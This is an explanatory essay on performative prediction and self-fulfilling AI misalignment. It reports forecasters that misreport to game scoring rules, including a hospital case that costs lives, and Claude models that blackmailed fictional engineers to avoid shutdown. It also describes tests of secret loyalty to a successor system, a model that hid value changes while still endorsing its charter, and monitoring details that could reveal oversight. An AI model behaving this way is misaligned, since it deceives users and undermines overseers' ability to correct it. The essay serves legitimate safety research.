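A different scoring rule can solve part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, some rule brings the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the resulting probability. But these rules reward accuracy very unevenly. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake on a forecast near two-thirds and only a few cents on one near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee such closeness, and when the influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation for two-outcome events.

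A perfectly accurate forecaster may still have a reason to steer outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when any of several forecasts of a bank run would prove accurate if published, a scoring rule that makes forecasts accurate still favours either the lowest or the highest, regardless of the effect on depositors. Training that treats past outcomes as fixed avoids this preference, but the resulting forecast depends on where training started, which could be near the highest.

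### A forecast for each action

Users can instead ask what would happen under each action they might take, like a judge who sees a separate prediction for each possible sentence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. In the paper's example, a government imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50 percent, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can then be correct, but a conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government does.

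The list of actions must be detailed enough to include the choices that a forecast could influence. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant. A forecast that she won't enjoy one of them could lead her to order something cheap there, and the forecast did not specify what she would order.

Even with a complete list, the forecaster can influence which action the user takes. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. Among one type of patient, 90 percent die without extra care and 20 percent with it. If the hospital asks for a single forecast, exactly 70 percent scores best, and it is just low enough to prevent the extra care. If the hospital asks for two forecasts and chooses the action with fewer predicted deaths, the forecaster can get an even better score by misreporting.

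| Forecast | Hospital's choice | Deaths per 100 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, single forecast | No extra care | 90 | 0.13 |
| 90% without extra care, 20% with it | Extra care | 20 | 0.16 |
| 90% without extra care, 95% with it | No extra care | 90 | 0.09 |

The false forecast in the last row causes 70 more deaths per hundred patients, but it improves the score because deaths are more predictable without the extra care. As with withdrawn life support, the error never shows up in the records because none of these patients receives the care.

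In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this in general when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for a wider range of ways people might respond to forecasts.

Each way around the result has a drawback. The hospital could sometimes choose at random, which would test both forecasts but deny some patients the extra care. It could pay the forecaster for each survivor, but that would give up the condition that the rule treat all outcomes alike. Such payments are easy to set when survival is the only goal, but a government would struggle to put a number on everything it values. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the actual death rate among many similar patients, ignoring the uncertainty that no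 forecaster could remove. The second and third rows of the table would then both have an error of zero. The forecaster would no longer gain by misreporting, but would lose nothing by it either unless some patients received the extra care.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two forecasters and score each by how much more accurate it is than the others. With two forecasters, one's gain is always the other's loss. For each action, the hospital uses whichever forecast is more favourable, then takes the action that looks best.

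Suppose both forecasters claim that 95 percent of patients will die with extra care. The hospital withholds the care, and both score zero. But either one could do better by reporting the true figure of 20 percent. The hospital would then provide the care, and 20 percent would die. The honest forecaster would have an expected squared error of 0.16, compared with

(0.95 − 0.20)² + 0.16 = 0.7225

for the other, and would win by 0.5625. False forecasts that lead to the wrong treatment are therefore unstable. Steering the hospital towards more predictable deaths doesn't help either forecaster, because it makes the other's task easier by the same amount.

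Hudson proves that the user chooses the best action in every equilibrium, where no forecaster could do better by changing only its own report. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident. The method also works for long lists of actions. By repeatedly dividing the list in half, the user could find the best of 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons.

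The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and cares only about its score, and that the user follows the rule. The first assumption matters most in practice. If training on the same flawed records led two models to predict that extra care is useless, neither could gain by correcting the other. Forecasters also have less incentive to be honest about actions the user doesn't take. Hudson shows that users can strengthen this incentive by choosing at random, but only among actions they would find acceptable.

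Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let models benefit from their effect on the user's choice. Models trained without competition became very accurate about the actions users chose, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early improvement. Users' results also stopped improving earlier, and at a lower level, than with competing forecasters. A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster than removing the reward for it. Because Hudson built the incentive to manipulate into the training, these experiments test competition as a remedy but don't show how often the problem would arise without that built-in incentive.

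### Predicting what a patient wants

A forecaster can also influence the preferences it predicts. Doctors want to treat unconscious patients as the patients would wish, but most of these patients have left no written instructions, and their relatives often guess wrong. Some researchers therefore propose a machine-learning model that predicts a patient's preferences. Sharadin argues in *Predicting and Preferring* that developers must first show that such a model has no incentive to shape those preferences.

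The argument starts from the claim that training rewards accuracy however a model achieves it, so a model could score better by steering patients' preferences towards its predictions. Such steering is possible because people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and Sharadin thinks recommendations of songs and films already have this effect.

Sharadin imagines a doctor whose software has predicted that a patient prefers radiation. When the patient says she would rather have surgery, the doctor tries to protect the software's accuracy score by showing her gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps. Doctors may sometimes try to change a patient's mind for her own good, for example to persuade her to accept a blood transfusion, but a better accuracy score doesn't benefit her.

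Sharadin accepts that a prediction may change someone's preference as a side effect. For example, telling someone that she prefers radiation may make her prefer it. But Sharadin objects to changing her preference in order to make the prediction accurate. Sharadin thinks that, until developers can rule this out, ethics committees should block research on such models that involves patients.

This seems right for a model that learns from patients who have seen its predictions. It is too strict for a model that developers fit once to a survey of people who have not seen its predictions, because that model cannot improve its score by changing anyone's mind. An unconscious patient cannot read a prediction, so it cannot change their preferences either. In later training, developers could avoid rewarding the model for changing people's minds by scoring it only against preferences that people state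 before they see its prediction. This would apply the idea of the counterfactual oracle without withholding anything a patient needs.

### Writing about AI as a prediction

Predictions about AI may also affect how AI systems behave. A large language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers then teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. The pretraining text includes novels, news reports and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that has learned from this text how AI systems are expected to behave may behave that way when told that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people it is meant to serve.

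In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained two versions of its Claude model on invented documents. The documents for the first version described Claude as constantly cheating on tasks to get a better score, and those for the second said it never did. According to AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the first version was more likely to cheat, but post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the difference.

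Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary text. For another, the researchers replaced most text about AI with other material. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

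The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice of two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the current system. Some questions came from articles about AI safety, and the artificial documents described similar situations. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

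| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

There is stronger evidence here that good examples help than that bad ones harm. Adding documents about misaligned AI made no difference on the textbook questions. The filter reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 points, but it removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as frightening stories, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of text was responsible.

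The benefit of the good examples survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with those examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model trained with bad examples also did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their test had the models choose between two written answers, which is much simpler than acting over a long task.

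### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used the same artificial documents on a model similar to o4-mini. The company trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, without any safety training.

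On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds of document mostly led to similar behaviour, and both versions with extra documents did at least as well as the one without. In tests where the models carried out tasks, OpenAI found no significant difference on average. Documents about misaligned AI sometimes led to better behaviour, possibly because reading about failures makes it easier for a model to learn in later training what to avoid.

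Anthropic found a more lasting effect. In earlier tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that post-training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that act on those values. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. They report that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

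In a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, and Kutasov and colleagues did not train a comparable model without the bad stories. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas also reduced the average rate of misconduct in three tests, from 22 percent to about 1 percent.

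The results from OpenAI and Anthropic do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI used fictional scenarios and left out safety training, while Anthropic's documents explained the values behind the behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) help explain why results vary so much. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about systems that followed a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about systems that maximised profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

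When the motives later conflicted, the largest model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13 percent. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. In the reverse case, a similar change in favour of the charter reduced profit-seeking from 92 to 46 percent.

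Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in one simple invented world, and they expect leading companies to have better methods. Still, if a few later examples can override what a model has read, as their result suggests, stories about evil AI may be fairly easy to counteract, but developers cannot rely on stories about good AI for protection.

### Filtering the text or keeping it

Some people have told the AI Futures Project to stop publishing work like *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers. The group replies that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does, and that one more story hardly matters among everything a model is trained on. The second point is a fair defence of an individual writer, but it does not settle whether all such writing together has an effect.

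The group's better argument is that companies can decide what their models are trained on. If the text proves harmful, a company can remove it from the training data while people can still read it. Public silence would deprive voters, legislators and researchers of warnings they may need, and would not remove what people have already written.

Filtering also has drawbacks. Tice and colleagues point out that a model trained without this material has hardly any examples of AI systems facing high-stakes choices. Many of their examples of good behavior describe a system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, and a strict filter might remove these. Adding such examples worked much better than filtering alone, and combining the two worked about as well as adding the examples alone. But the added examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, while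 filtering lowered them by about 1 point.

On this evidence, a developer has more reason to add good examples than to remove every account of misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues make an exception for some technical details, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because a model could use them to detect when it is being monitored. A company could keep these details from the models it monitors and still train a separate model on them to help its safety researchers.
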